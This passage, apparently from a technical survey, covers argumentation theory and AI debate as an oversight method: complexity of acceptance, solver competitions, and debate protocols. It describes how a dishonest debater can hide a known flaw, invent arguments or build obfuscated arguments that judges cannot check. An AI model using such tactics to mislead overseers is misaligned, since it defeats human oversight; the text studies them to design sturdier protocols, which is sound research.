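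In their first results, they assumed that debaters want to get as many of their own arguments accepted as possible, and that they can hide arguments but not invent them. Rahwan, Larson and Tohmé later called this preference highly restricted in *A Characterisation of Strategy-Proofness for Grounded Argumentation Semantics*. That paper instead assumes that each debater has one focal argument it wants the judge to accept, and it also considers debaters who lie. The coder's focal argument in the patch debate is A.

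If debaters can only hide arguments, revealing everything is best for a debater whose own arguments never indirectly attack its focal argument, meaning through an odd number of attacks. Suppose the coder could win the grounded game for A while hiding some arguments. The opponent in that game only plays arguments that are an odd number of attacks away from A. If none of the hidden arguments is an odd number of attacks away, revealing them gives the opponent no new moves, and the coder's winning strategy still works. The coder's arguments C and F are two and four attacks away from A, so the coder loses nothing by revealing them.

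The situation is different if the coder also knows W, "the lock fails under heavy load". W attacks C, which attacks B, which attacks A, so W is three attacks away from A. Suppose the reviewer has made only B. If the coder hides W, C defeats B and A is in. If the coder reveals W and nothing answers it, C is out, B is in and A is out. Hiding W also gives the coder two accepted arguments instead of one, so the coder does better by hiding it under the earlier assumption about preferences too.

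AI oversight is supposed to bring out information like W. Debate relies on the opponent for this, in this case the reviewer, who gains by revealing W. The coder can therefore hide W only if the reviewer can't find it, which is most likely when the flaw lies in something only the coder has seen, such as the results of a private test.

A debater with a second choice may have a further reason to keep quiet. Mailly and Rossit describe a negotiation in which an agent wants the other side to accept offer 1 but would settle for offer 2. The other side has raised three objections to offer 1. The agent has an answer to one of them, but it also attacks offer 2. Answers to the other two objections exist, but they attack each other, so the agent can never get both accepted. The verdict against offer 1 is therefore settled. An agent who knows this should stop defending offer 1 and switch to offer 2. Without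 knowing this, the agent will probably give the one answer it has, which can't save offer 1 and damages offer 2.

The condition on odd chains does not protect against lying, because an invented argument can help the focal argument if it is an even number of attacks away. If the coder makes up F and the reviewer can't rebut it, A is accepted. AI debaters can invent arguments, so besides rules that reward disclosure, the judge needs a way to check F or an opponent who can check it. Pan, Larson and Rahwan, in *Argumentation Mechanism Design for Preferred Semantics*, study honest disclosure under the preferred semantics, where the judge may also have to choose between several extensions.

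Rahwan and Larson's debaters all reveal their arguments at the same time, so none of them speaks last. In an AI debate with turns, the coder could save F for the end, when the reviewer can no longer answer with G. The stopping rule removes this advantage if G is on the list, because G is still relevant after F, so the judge has to ask the reviewer for it before stopping. If G isn't on the list, the judge stops as soon as the coder has made F.

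## The computational cost of deciding acceptance

A judge who has drawn the graph, and perhaps listed everything that could still join it, has to compute the verdict. In a single chain this only means counting rebuttals. In other frameworks it can take far too long, which is why the police intake system settles for an approximation. Complexity theory describes how quickly the work grows with the size of a finite framework in the worst case. (In an infinite framework, the search may never end at all.)

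Computer scientists sort yes-or-no questions into classes:

- P contains the questions that a computer can answer in a number of steps bounded by a polynomial, such as $n^2$ or $n^3$, in the size $n$ of the input.
- NP contains the questions for which every "yes" has a short certificate, meaning evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time.
- coNP contains the questions for which every "no" has such a certificate.
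- The second level of the polynomial hierarchy contains the questions for which every "yes" (in the class $\Sigma_2^p$) or every "no" (in $\Pi_2^p$) has a short certificate that a computer could check in polynomial time if it got instant answers to NP questions.
- PSPACE, the class in the best-known theorem about AI debate, contains the questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

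A question is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and a computer can quickly translate every other question in the class into it. Complete questions are therefore the hardest in their class. On the standard assumption that P and NP differ, no method answers an NP-complete question quickly in every case.

| Semantics | Is this set an extension? | Credulous acceptance | Sceptical acceptance |
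|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded | P | P | P |
| Complete | P | NP-complete | P |
| Stable | P | NP-complete | coNP-complete |
| Preferred | coNP-complete | NP-complete | $\Pi_2^p$-complete |
| Stage | coNP-complete | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete | $\Pi_2^p$-complete |
| Weakly preferred | in PSPACE | in PSPACE | in PSPACE |

Acceptance under the grounded semantics is easy to decide because building the grounded extension takes at most $n$ rounds. Sceptical acceptance under the complete semantics is equally easy, since an argument belongs to every complete extension exactly when it belongs to the grounded one. In the stable row, every argument counts as sceptically accepted when there are no stable extensions. A judge who wants to exclude that case must also confirm that a stable extension exists. *Justification, stability and relevance in incomplete argumentation frameworks* places the combined question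 in the class DP, where each problem combines an NP question with a coNP question.

For weak admissibility, the bound follows from the recursive definition. To test a set $E$, a program goes through the sets in the reduct that contain an attacker of $E$ and runs the same test on each. The reduct is smaller every time, so a framework of $n$ arguments needs at most $n$ nested tests, and the program needs to store only one set for each. The running time can still be enormous, because each test may require exponentially many others.

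### Turning a formula into a debate

Credulous acceptance is NP-complete because any logical formula can be turned into a framework. Dunne's four conditions on $y$ and $z$ contradicted each other. Without the second one, they are

$$(y \lor z) \land (\neg y \lor z) \land (\neg y \lor \neg z).$$

The attacks are the same as in Dunne's dispute. Call the disputed argument, that all the conditions can hold together, $\Phi$, and call its attackers $C_1$, $C_2$ and $C_3$, where $C_1$ can be read as "the first condition fails". With the replies $y$, $\neg y$, $z$ and $\neg z$, that makes eight arguments. The framework has one preferred extension for each choice of truth values:

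| $y$ | $z$ | Condition that fails | Preferred extension |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | third | $\{y, z, C_3\}$ |
| true | false | second | $\{y, \neg z, C_2\}$ |
| false | true | none | $\{\neg y, z, \Phi\}$ |
| false | false | first | $\{\neg y, \neg z, C_1\}$ |

When a condition fails, nothing in the extension attacks it, so it joins the extension and defeats $\Phi$. $\Phi$ remains undefeated only when the extension contains both $\neg y$ and $z$.

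The number of possible truth assignments doubles with each new variable, but the framework has only $2n + m + 1$ arguments for $n$ variables and $m$ conditions, so it is quick to build. A fast general method for credulous acceptance would therefore also quickly decide whether a formula can be satisfied, which is the standard NP-complete problem. All four extensions in the table are stable, so the stable semantics is no easier. Ruling out odd cycles doesn't help either, because this framework has none.

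### The second search in sceptical acceptance

Sceptical acceptance is hard to decide partly because an argument may have to belong to exponentially many extensions. If we add an argument $U$ that only $\Phi$ attacks, then $U$ belongs to every preferred extension exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable. A single extension that omits $U$ proves that $U$ is not sceptically accepted, which is why deciding sceptical acceptance is in coNP under the stable semantics.

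Under the preferred semantics, that proof can itself be hard to check. Dvořák, Gaggl and colleagues (2011), in *Making Use of Advances in Answer-Set Programming for Abstract Argumentation Systems*, list deciding whether a given set is a preferred extension as coNP-complete. To see why, suppose we leave out $U$ and add an argument $W$ that attacks itself, $y$, $\neg y$, $z$ and $\neg z$, and that is attacked by $\Phi$. An admissible set can then contain a truth value only if it also contains $\Phi$ to defend it against $W$, and it can contain $\Phi$ only if its truth values satisfy every condition. The empty set is therefore a preferred extension exactly when the formula cannot be satisfied. So even for the empty set, confirming that no larger set is admissible can mean ruling out every assignment of truth values.

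To refute sceptical acceptance, a judge may have to search for a set that leaves the argument out, then search through all the larger sets to confirm that the first is maximal. A stable extension doesn't need the second search, since the judge only has to check that the set attacks every argument outside it.

Under the preferred semantics, an admissible set that attacks an argument is enough to show that the argument is not sceptically accepted, because any preferred extension containing that set must leave the argument out. If the framework has no odd cycles, such a set exists for every argument that is not sceptically accepted, because every preferred extension is stable and attacks whatever it leaves out. Sceptical acceptance is then in coNP. The general case is harder because such a set may not exist when a preferred extension leaves the argument undecided, neither containing nor attacking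 it.

### Why uncertainty usually adds a level

In an incomplete framework, a program also has to search the completions. The table combines results from Mailly and *Justification, stability and relevance in incomplete argumentation frameworks*. Each problem is complete for the class listed. The third level of the polynomial hierarchy relates to the second as the second does to NP and coNP.

| Semantics and attitude | Possibly accepted | Necessarily accepted (settled as in) | Is an uncertain element relevant? |
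|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded | NP | coNP | NP |
| Stable, credulous | NP | $\Pi_2^p$ | $\Sigma_2^p$ |
| Stable, sceptical | $\Sigma_2^p$ | coNP | $\Sigma_2^p$ |
| Preferred, credulous | NP | $\Pi_2^p$ | $\Sigma_2^p$ |
| Preferred, sceptical | $\Sigma_3^p$ | $\Pi_2^p$ | $\Sigma_3^p$ |

Deciding whether a verdict is settled as out is in the same complexity class as deciding whether it is settled as in. For Mailly and Rossit's broader test, a program may also have to show that the argument is not possibly accepted. The complexity class of this check is the complement of the one in the first column of results, so it is coNP under the grounded semantics and $\Pi_3^p$ for sceptical acceptance under the preferred semantics.

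The formula framework shows where the extra complexity comes from. If $y$, $\neg y$, $z$ and $\neg z$ are uncertain in the original set of eight arguments, choosing a completion amounts to choosing truth values, because under the grounded semantics each of the four is in only if it is present and its negation is absent. $\Phi$ is in for only one of the 16 completions, the one with $\neg y$ and $z$ but without $y$ and $\neg z$. Grounded acceptance is in P for each completion, but finding one where $\Phi$ is accepted is as hard as satisfying the formula.

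The additional search doesn't always raise the complexity by a level. An argument is possibly credulously accepted if some completion has an extension containing it. A certificate can include both the completion and the extension, so the problem stays in NP. An argument is necessarily sceptically accepted if every extension of every completion contains it, which again requires only a single search over completions and extensions together. The complexity does go up a level when the question mixes "every" and "some", such as whether every completion has some extension containing the argument.

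Deciding relevance is one complexity level higher in every row, because the program has to check that the argument is accepted under one choice about the uncertain element and not accepted under the other. The search for a completion can include at most one of these checks.

Questions about a whole set of arguments are much easier to decide. According to Xiong and Zhang, checking whether a given set is an extension in some completion, or in every completion, takes polynomial time under the admissible, stable, complete and grounded semantics. A judge can therefore save much computation by making each debater name its entire case. Under the preferred semantics the two questions remain hard ($\Sigma_2^p$-complete and coNP-complete, respectively), because the set must be maximal.

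### Frameworks in which acceptance is easy

Ordyniak and Szeider list four types of framework for which both credulous and sceptical acceptance take polynomial time.

In frameworks without even-length cycles, including those with no cycles at all, the grounded extension is the only preferred one, so computing it answers both questions.

In symmetric frameworks, every attack is mutual. If no argument attacks itself, every conflict-free set defends itself, since each member attacks whatever attacks it. Every argument is then credulously accepted, and only those without attackers are sceptically accepted.

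A framework is bipartite if its arguments divide into two sides with no attacks within either side. A debate has this form if neither debater's arguments conflict with one another. We can find what one side can defend by starting with all its arguments and repeatedly discarding any that has an attacker no remaining argument attacks. The arguments left form the largest admissible set on that side, which contains all of the side's credulously accepted arguments. An argument is sceptically accepted if none of its attackers is credulously accepted. In the patch debate with the deadlock between D and E, no argument is discarded on either side, so all five are credulously accepted and none is sceptically accepted. The debate in which the coder answered B with both a single-threaded and a multithreaded design is not bipartite, because those two replies attack each other.

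Real disputes may fall just outside these types. Ordyniak and Szeider measure a framework's distance from a type as the smallest number of arguments, $k$, whose removal leaves a framework of that type. If removing $k$ arguments leaves a framework without cycles, a program can try each of the $3^k$ ways to label those arguments in, out or undecided. For each one, it works out the remaining labels and discards the result if it breaks the rules.

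In the deadlocked patch debate, removing D is enough:

| Label tried for D | Labels that follow |
|---|---|
| in | B in; A, C and E out |
| out | A, C and E in; B out |
| undecided | all undecided |

These are the framework's three complete extensions. With $k = 10$ there would be 59,049 labellings to try, and with $k = 20$ about 3.5 billion. But the work for each labelling grows only polynomially with the framework's size, so the rest of the framework could be very large. The formula framework needs one removal for each variable, so its difficulty comes from the number of separate standoffs.

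The same idea works less well for frameworks without even cycles, because the exponent of the polynomial in Ordyniak and Szeider's method grows with $k$. It fails for symmetric and bipartite frameworks, where acceptance can be intractable even at a distance of one. For instance, if every attack by a truth value on a condition in the formula framework is made mutual, the only one-way attacks left are those on $\Phi$, so removing $\Phi$ leaves a symmetric framework. Accepting $\Phi$ still requires truth values that satisfy every condition, so the problem is as hard as before, even though $\Phi$ is the only argument that does not attack its attackers back.

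Another useful measure is treewidth, which is low when the graph resembles a tree if we ignore the direction of the arrows. A chain has treewidth 1 and a ring has treewidth 2. A program can divide a graph of low treewidth into small overlapping pieces and combine partial answers from one piece to the next. In *QBF as an Alternative to Courcelle's Theorem*, Lampis, Mengel and Mitsou (2018) show that, for a framework of size $n$ and treewidth $k$ under the preferred semantics, credulous acceptance can be decided in time $2^{O(k)}n$ and sceptical acceptance in time $2^{2^{O(k)}}n$. For a fixed treewidth, both times grow in proportion to the size of the framework, but the second is doubly exponential in the treewidth. They prove that this can't be substantially improved unless there is a surprisingly fast method for satisfying logical formulas.

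Treewidth and distance from acyclicity measure different things. A framework made up of many separate pairs of arguments that attack each other has low treewidth but a large distance. If every argument attacks all later ones, there are no cycles, so the distance is zero, but the treewidth is as high as possible for that number of arguments.

### What solvers manage in practice

The International Competition on Computational Models of Argumentation (ICCMA) tests solvers every two years. In February 2026, Wallner announced the final results of the latest round in *ICCMA 2025*. The organisers used 322 frameworks, each with at least 100 arguments, and gave solvers 20 minutes per question (Apostolakis, Popescu and Wallner, *Sixth International Competition on Computational Models of Argumentation*). A solver's score is its average time in seconds, counting each failure to finish as 2,400, so the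 score puts an upper limit on how many times the solver failed.

| Question | Best score | Frameworks solved by the best solver |
|---|---|---|
| Credulous, stable | 72.9 | at least 313 |
| Credulous, preferred | 88.2 | at least 311 |
| Sceptical, stable | 103.2 | at least 309 |
| Sceptical, preferred | 127.2 | at least 305 |

The order matches the theory, with sceptical acceptance under the preferred semantics the slowest to decide. Even there, the best solver finished about 95% of the frameworks. Many successful solvers reverse the formula translation by expressing the framework as a formula and passing it to a program that specialises in satisfying formulas.

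A framework's size alone is a poor predictor of how hard it is to solve. *Diversity of Extensions in Abstract Argumentation* (2026) drew on the same collection and kept 270 instances after excluding frameworks with more than 1,000 arguments. The previous competition included frameworks with up to 2.5 million arguments. Järvisalo, Lehtonen and Niskanen report in *ICCMA 2023* that at least one solver answered the credulous question under the preferred semantics for 314 of its 329 frameworks, and the sceptical question for 303. On some second-level tasks, however, no solver could finish certain frameworks with only 301 to 1,489 arguments.

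The grounded extension was also a good substitute for the harder sceptical test. harper++, a solver in the 2023 track for approximate solvers, classified an argument as sceptically accepted only if it was in the grounded extension. Under the preferred semantics, it was right on 300 of the 303 frameworks with a known answer. Most of those answers were "no", which makes a high score easier, but 32 were "yes", and the solver missed at most three of them. Many of the competition's frameworks are artificial, so the shortcut could do worse on debates full of floating arguments, which the grounded semantics never accepts.

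A debate also changes with every statement. In the 2025 track for changing frameworks, solvers had to answer a sequence of questions within the 20-minute limit. Credulous acceptance is the same question under the complete and preferred semantics. The best score for it under the complete semantics was 354.8, so that solver completed at least 85% of the sequences.

Most debate transcripts will be far smaller than these frameworks. Twenty arguments have about a million subsets, few enough for a computer to check them all. *ArgRE* (2026) describes a system in which several agents negotiate requirements. Its graphs have fewer than 30 arguments, and a solver takes under a second. Adding formal argumentation still makes an average run 85 seconds longer, with almost all of that time spent on steps other than solving. For a debate of this size, drawing the right graph is a more serious problem than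 computing the labels. Computation becomes a concern when the judge tries to include every argument that could still be made.

### What a debater can prove to a judge

A judge doesn't have to do the search if a debater can supply a certificate. The debater can prove credulous acceptance by naming an admissible set that contains the argument. The judge can check the set quickly even if finding it took days.

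No comparable certificate is known that works for every denial. A debater may correctly believe that nobody can defend an argument but have no short way to show it. If every such denial had a short, quickly checkable certificate, NP and coNP would be equal, contrary to the standard assumption. The competition's rules reflect this difference by requiring solvers to supply a set when they answer "yes" to credulous acceptance or "no" to sceptical acceptance, but not when they give the opposite answers.

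A proof of a negative answer can be too long to be useful, just as a successful rebuttal can take exponentially many moves. To check that a solver's preferred extensions were maximal, Järvisalo and colleagues used another program to search for a larger one and record a proof if none existed. In ten cases, that program ran out of memory while building the proof.

The same asymmetry affects a judge who wants to declare a verdict settled. Under the grounded semantics, a debater who thinks the verdict is still open can name two completions with different results, and the judge can quickly compute both. A debater who thinks it is settled has to show that no completion would change it, and may have no short proof of this. So it makes sense to ask the side that wants the debate to continue which missing arguments would change the verdict.

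## What debate protocols for AI oversight guarantee

A judge who can only check certificates can verify a single debater's "yes" answer to any NP question. If a second debater can rebut the first, the same judge can settle much harder questions, including many with no known short certificate. Researchers have proved several such theorems about AI debate, which differ mainly in how much computing power they assume the honest debater has.

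### Why optimal debate reaches PSPACE

Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with an algorithm $H$ that runs in polynomial time. If $H$ has to answer a question $q$ alone, it can handle the questions in P. If a debater, Alice, supplies a statement $x_0$ for $H$ to check, the answer is "yes" when some $x_0$ makes $H$ accept, which covers NP. If an opponent, Bob, may reply with $x_1$, the answer is "yes" when some $x_0$ makes $H$ accept whatever $x_1$ is. This reaches $\Sigma_2^p$, and each further statement adds another "some" or "every":

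$$\exists x_0\, \forall x_1\, \exists x_2 \cdots\; H(q, x_0, x_1, x_2, \ldots)$$

By a standard theorem, every problem in PSPACE has this form if the number of statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question. Alice picks the "some" statements and Bob the "every" statements, so Alice has a winning strategy exactly when the answer is "yes". Every problem in PSPACE therefore has a polynomial-time judge with whom optimal debate gives the right answer.

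Suppose the question is how many prime numbers lie below $2^{100}$. Alice states a total and a count for each half of the range. If the total is wrong, at least one of the two counts must be wrong or they don't add up to the total. Bob picks a half with a wrong count, Alice splits it again, and after 100 rounds a single number remains. The judge has to check that each pair of counts adds up and test whether that number is prime.

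### One path through a tree nobody writes down

The complexity results for Dung's semantics measure work relative to the size of a graph that is already written out. A tree of rebuttals is easy to label by that measure, but the tree of possible debates about the primes has about $10^{30}$ leaves. The PSPACE theorem measures the judge's work relative to the length of the question, which is tiny by comparison, and assumes the debaters know which branch wins.

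The verdict therefore depends on optimal play. If Alice's total is wrong but Bob once picks a half with a correct count, Alice has only true counts to defend from then on and wins. The theorem covers only perfect play by both sides, so it doesn't show whether a particular transcript is trustworthy. Irving and colleagues call the theorem an analogy and don't expect trainable systems to solve everything in PSPACE.

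If the debaters do play perfectly, the judge hardly has to read anything. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, count how many bits of the question and transcript a judge must look at. When the debate is over, Alice writes out every step of the calculation that the judge would have used to pick a winner. Bob either accepts this or points to one step as wrong, and the judge checks only that step. If the calculation is a circuit of $m$ logic gates, the judge reads $\log_2 m$ bits to find out which gate Bob means, then the gate's output and its two inputs. That makes

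$$\log_2 m + 3$$

bits in all. For a question of $n$ bits this grows like $\log n$ whenever the original judge runs in polynomial time. The paper also proves the converse. The questions that a judge can settle by reading on the order of $\log n$ bits are exactly those in PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE with some fixed extra information for each input length.

The paper estimates that the judge needs to read about 20 bits for a million-bit input, which is close to the minimum for any protocol if the answer depends on every bit of the question. A judge who reads $\ell$ bits, choosing each based on the previous ones, can reach fewer than $2^\ell$ different positions over all possible debates, so $\ell$ must be at least $\log_2 n$. A more complicated judging procedure would need more bits. With $n^2$ gates, the formula gives 43 bits. Both numbers are small enough that the judge's time is no obstacle.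 However, the theorem assumes that debaters have unlimited computing power, which real ones don't.

### Flaws that neither debater can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes debates between people about physics questions. Barnes and Christiano repeatedly encountered dishonest arguments that both debaters knew contained a mistake, although neither could say where it was. They called these obfuscated arguments.

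A simple illustration uses RSA-2048, a published 2,048-bit number that is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, but nobody knows an efficient way to find its factors. Alice claims that it has no prime factors, because there are none below some number $X$ and none above $X$. At least one of these two statements is false. Bob has to choose which one to challenge, but he can't choose reliably unless he can factor the number.

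This debate would take about 1,024 halvings to reach the smaller factor, which has at most 1,024 bits. That is well within a polynomial limit on the number of statements. But if Bob guesses at every round, the chance of ending at the factor is about $2^{-1024}$. A perfect player exists in theory, which is all the PSPACE theorem requires, but no real system could play perfectly.

Demski's argument for debate assumed that every bad argument has a defeater. Alice's argument has one, the factor itself. Her claim would be out in a graph of every possible argument, which would include this attack, but it stays in because nobody makes the attack in the transcript. For debate to reject a bad argument, the honest debater must be able to find its defeater.

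Bob could reply that one of the two statements must be false, without saying which. This is true, and Bob can support it with a proof that the primality test works. Alice can answer that there must be a mistake somewhere in that proof. The judge then has two long arguments and a vague complaint against each. Any step the judge checks in Bob's argument will be correct, and any step in Alice's almost certainly will be too.

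Barnes and Christiano doubted that this example would fool anyone, because people can learn that factoring is hard and checking a proof is easy. The physics debates worried them more because, as far as they could tell, a simple recipe could produce an obfuscated argument for every question they were studying. The dishonest debater picks a sub-claim that is probably true if its answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if its answer is wrong. It argues that the sub-claim supports the answer, then defends the sub-claim in the same way. After enough repetitions, the debater is either defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to prove anything.

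Honest arguments weren't easy to tell apart from dishonest ones, because both were long and depended on many steps. In two partly worked-out examples with around 30 steps each, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident of a step to side with the honest debater. If each of 30 independent steps has a 99% chance of being correct, the chance that all of them are correct is only 74%.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that when debaters are limited to polynomial time, the analogy supports trust only in conclusions in MA, the class of questions whose "yes" answers have a short proof that a randomised judge can check. A single debater with a certificate can offer nearly as much. They thought a judge could still rely on an argument if a random search would expose its flaws, either because the argument is small or because a few mistakes would not overturn it. Researchers have pursued both possibilities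 in later protocols.

### Writing out the whole argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) keeps the argument small enough to search. Alice must write out her complete reasoning in steps that a person could check. Bob names one step, and the judge checks it. Alice can't hide a missing factor, because her transcript would have to rule out an astronomical number of candidates one by one. If the reasoning takes $T$ steps, the honest side needs time proportional to about $T \log T$, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgments doesn't grow with $T$.

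The protocol uses two debaters because the model treats human judgment as a black box that answers questions by an unknown process. Classic theorems show that a single prover can convince a weak judge of any true claim in PSPACE, but they require a full mathematical description of every step, so they don't apply when some steps consist of asking a person.

People also disagree, so another version lets Alice state probabilities. In the paper's example, Alice reviews the literature on whether caffeine helps college students learn and leaves out one study, estimating that three quarters of people would find a clear flaw in its methods. If Bob objects, human raters examine the study. Alice wins if roughly three quarters of them see the flaw.

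This version works only if small errors in the probabilities don't add up to a large error in the conclusion. Let $K$ be the largest factor by which the calculation can magnify such an error. The number of human judgments then grows with $K^2$. That number is constant if $K$ is, but even for $K = 1$, the sample size in the published protocol is about 20 million. Proofs of this kind rarely try to keep constants small, so a practical version might need far fewer judgments, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that.

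Writing out the complete argument is the larger burden. In the pull-request debate that ended with the version of a library, the coder could wait for an objection and answer only that. Under doubly-efficient debate, the coder would have to document every part of the code in advance, in enough detail to answer any plausible objection. The protocol also can't feasibly settle the number of primes below $2^{100}$, because the complete argument has a step for every number in that range.

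### Estimating where the flaw might be

The prover-estimator protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues again lets Alice split claims as needed. Alice breaks a claim into $q$ sub-claims, and Bob estimates the probability that each is true instead of having to find the flaw. Alice then picks a sub-claim, says whether she claims Bob's estimate is too high or too low, and breaks that sub-claim down in turn.

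Each round compares Bob's estimate for a claim with the value implied by his estimates for its sub-claims. Alice scores if the two differ in the direction she predicted and loses points if they differ in the other direction. In the last round, a human judgment replaces the sub-claim estimates. The stakes rise every round so that an honest Alice who finally exposes an error in Bob's estimates recovers any points she lost earlier.

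Suppose Alice hides one false sub-claim among ten and neither side can tell which it is. Bob gives each a 10% chance of being false. Whichever one Alice picks is very probably true, so Bob's estimate is off by only 0.1. If Alice does the same again, the next error is about 0.01. The points at stake are proportional to the error, so Alice gains almost nothing from a flaw that nobody can find, though such a flaw would have won the debate under earlier protocols.

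A dishonest Bob can use small doubts against a true claim. If a claim needs all ten of its sub-claims to be true, a 10% doubt about each can add up to near-certainty that the claim is false, provided the doubts are about different cases. An honest Alice is therefore safe only if the breakdown has low sensitivity, meaning that if each sub-claim's answer is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$, the main claim's answer changes with probability at most $\rho\varepsilon$, for some modest $\rho$. When every sub-claim has to be true, $\rho$ is as large as $q$.

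Bob's guarantee doesn't need this condition. If a true claim has only sensitive breakdowns, the protocol rejects it, which is the safer mistake for oversight. The guarantee has other limits:

- It holds on average over a distribution of questions, so the verdict on a particular question can be wrong.
- Bob's winning strategy depends on Alice's. Training has to reach an equilibrium in which Alice commits to a strategy first and Bob responds to it.
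- The bound on Bob's computation contains a factor of $2^{3q}$. That is about a billion for ten sub-claims, and useless for a claim that rests on 99 papers.

The proof also shows only that a good Bob exists. It constructs one by correcting Bob's estimates wherever Alice could tell them from the truth. This procedure needs the true answers, so it can't serve as a training method. An earlier version of the paper had an error in its main theorem because it defined stability with conditional probabilities. The July 2026 version corrects the error.

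### Picking a sub-claim at random

Bob doesn't have to estimate anything in the protocol of Li and colleagues. The two sides first agree on a rule for getting from sub-claims to a claim, such as "the claim is true if most of these papers support it". Each round then has three steps:

1. Alice splits the current claim into sub-claims and says which are true. These answers must yield Alice's answer to the claim under the agreed rule, or Alice loses.
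2. Bob calculates the sensitivity of the split. If it exceeds an agreed limit $\rho$, Alice loses.
3. Otherwise, Bob picks a sub-claim at random, with probabilities that come from the same calculation, and the debate moves on to it.

After $d$ rounds, a person judges the one claim that is left, and Alice wins if the person agrees with Alice's answer.

Suppose there are 99 relevant papers and Alice says that 66 of them support the claim. If the claim is false, at most 49 really do, so Alice is wrong about at least 17 of the 66. If Bob picks one of the 66 at random, he has at least a 17/66 chance, or about 1/4, of finding one she is wrong about. If Alice instead says that only 50 papers support the claim, a single error would overturn it, and Bob's chance of finding that error falls to 1/50. He would have to check all 50 papers to be sure of finding it, but he can win without doing so by pointing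 out that the claim is this fragile.

For other rules, Bob gives each sub-claim a weight of zero or more. Bob makes the sum of all the weights as small as possible while keeping the total weight of any set of sub-claims whose reversal would change the answer at 1 or more. This smallest sum is called the fractional block sensitivity. In the first case above, Bob gives each of the 66 papers a weight of 1/17, for a sum of about 3.9. In the second, each of the 50 papers needs a weight of 1, for a sum of 50.

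Now suppose Alice's answer to the claim is wrong. Correcting all of Alice's wrong answers about the sub-claims would correct the answer to the claim, so those sub-claims form a set with a weight of at least 1. If Bob picks sub-claims in proportion to their weights, and the weights add up to at most $\rho$, the chance of picking a wrong one is at least $1/\rho$. Alice then has to defend a false answer in the next round, where the same reasoning applies. Over $d$ rounds, the chance of catching Alice is at least $\rho^{-d}$, so the number of debates needed is on the order of $\rho^d$:

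| Levels | Two thirds claimed ($\rho = 4$) | 50 of 99 claimed ($\rho = 50$) | Claims at the bottom of the full tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 50 | 99 |
| 2 | 16 | 2,500 | 9,801 |
| 3 | 64 | 125,000 | 970,299 |

With three levels and $\rho = 4$, about 190 debates give a 95% chance of catching a false claim. A single loss by Alice is enough to reject the claim, because she never loses when she is honest and correct.

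Honest play is the best strategy for each debater, Alice and Bob, whatever the other does, and this holds on every question, not just on average. For Alice, the guarantee requires that the claim be broken down with low sensitivity at every level, into sub-claims she can answer correctly. Bob only has to understand how the claim depends on the sub-claims, without knowing which are true. Alice therefore gains nothing by hiding a flaw where neither debater can find it, because Bob never looks for it.

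Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if the only way to use human judgment is to ask questions. Suppose every split has a sensitivity of at least $\rho$, the questions at the bottom are all different, and Bob and the judge together ask $m$ of them. However they choose the questions, some set of changed answers would reverse the main claim while having a probability of at most $m/\rho^d$ of showing up in what they asked. To reach the right verdict with probability $1 - \varepsilon$ in both cases, they need

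$$m \geq (1 - 2\varepsilon)\,\rho^d.$$

With $\rho = 4$, three levels and 95% reliability, that is 58 questions, compared with about 190 for the protocol.

### Claims that one mistake can overturn

The lower bound also means that debate cannot establish some true claims. Alice's argument about RSA-2048 has a sensitivity of only 2 at each split, because both halves have to be free of factors, but over 1,024 levels this multiplies to an infeasibly large $2^{1024}$. A mathematical proof has the same problem if one bad step invalidates it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having debaters support mathematical sub-claims with proofs that a computer can check, and keeping debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

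The claim that a patch is safe looks more like a proof than a survey of papers, because a single code path that releases the lock early makes it false, however many other paths are fine. Brown-Cohen and colleagues would have the coder supply enough overlapping tests that the conclusion survives doubts about any one of them. That may work for common faults, but it is hard to think of a rule that would be both insensitive and correct for a rare fault that none of the tests trigger.

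If a claim is robust enough for this kind of debate, the judge may not need a second debater. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) objects that debate assumes two equally capable systems, one of which is truthful. It shows that a single prover can convince a judge of a calculation's result if that result stays the same when a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the human answers in the calculation are wrong. The judge spot-checks some of the answers. In one version, which limits the prover to polynomial time, the number of checks is proportional to $1/\varepsilon$. Li and colleagues point out that this robustness is a special case of low sensitivity in which all the human answers have equal weight. The single prover also needs the whole calculation laid out at the start, whereas debaters can break a claim down as they go. Debate therefore still has an advantage, but a narrower one than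 the PSPACE theorem suggests.

### Debaters that have to learn the judge

Even if honesty is the best strategy, debaters may not learn it through training. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption that the debaters know how the judge will react. In its model, a Proposer answers a series of questions and a Responder argues back. After each debate, both debaters learn the judge's verdict but never the true answer.

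In one example, the same yes-or-no question comes up every time and the Proposer has two possible opening arguments. The judge gives the right answer after the strong opening whatever the Responder says, but after the weak one the verdict depends on the Responder's reply. If the Responder always argues against the proposed answer, the Proposer soon finds the right answer and the strong opening, with at most 1.5 mistakes on average.

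The usual objective gives the Responder no reason to do this. Under it, each debater minimises its worst-case losses, and in the worst case the Responder loses every debate. Every strategy is then equally good, including always supporting the proposed answer. If the Proposer starts with the wrong answer and the weak opening, which has a probability of 1/4, it keeps winning and never learns to do better. Lechner and colleagues fix this by counting only the losses that the Responder could have avoided.

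In another example, opposed debaters can be wrong half the time even with the better objective, while cooperating debaters make at most one mistake. That result assumes that both debaters want to find the right answer, which overseers can't take for granted.

A finding about unreliable judges seems more important in practice. For any number $D$, there are problems on which cooperating debaters make at most $D$ mistakes if the judge is perfect, but a number proportional to $Dk$ if the judge gets $k$ debates wrong. In ordinary online learning, where all but $k$ of the answers shown to the learner are correct, the number of mistakes eventually grows only about as fast as $k$. So debaters may often be wrong even when the judge who trains them is almost always right.

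### How the assumptions compare with an attack graph

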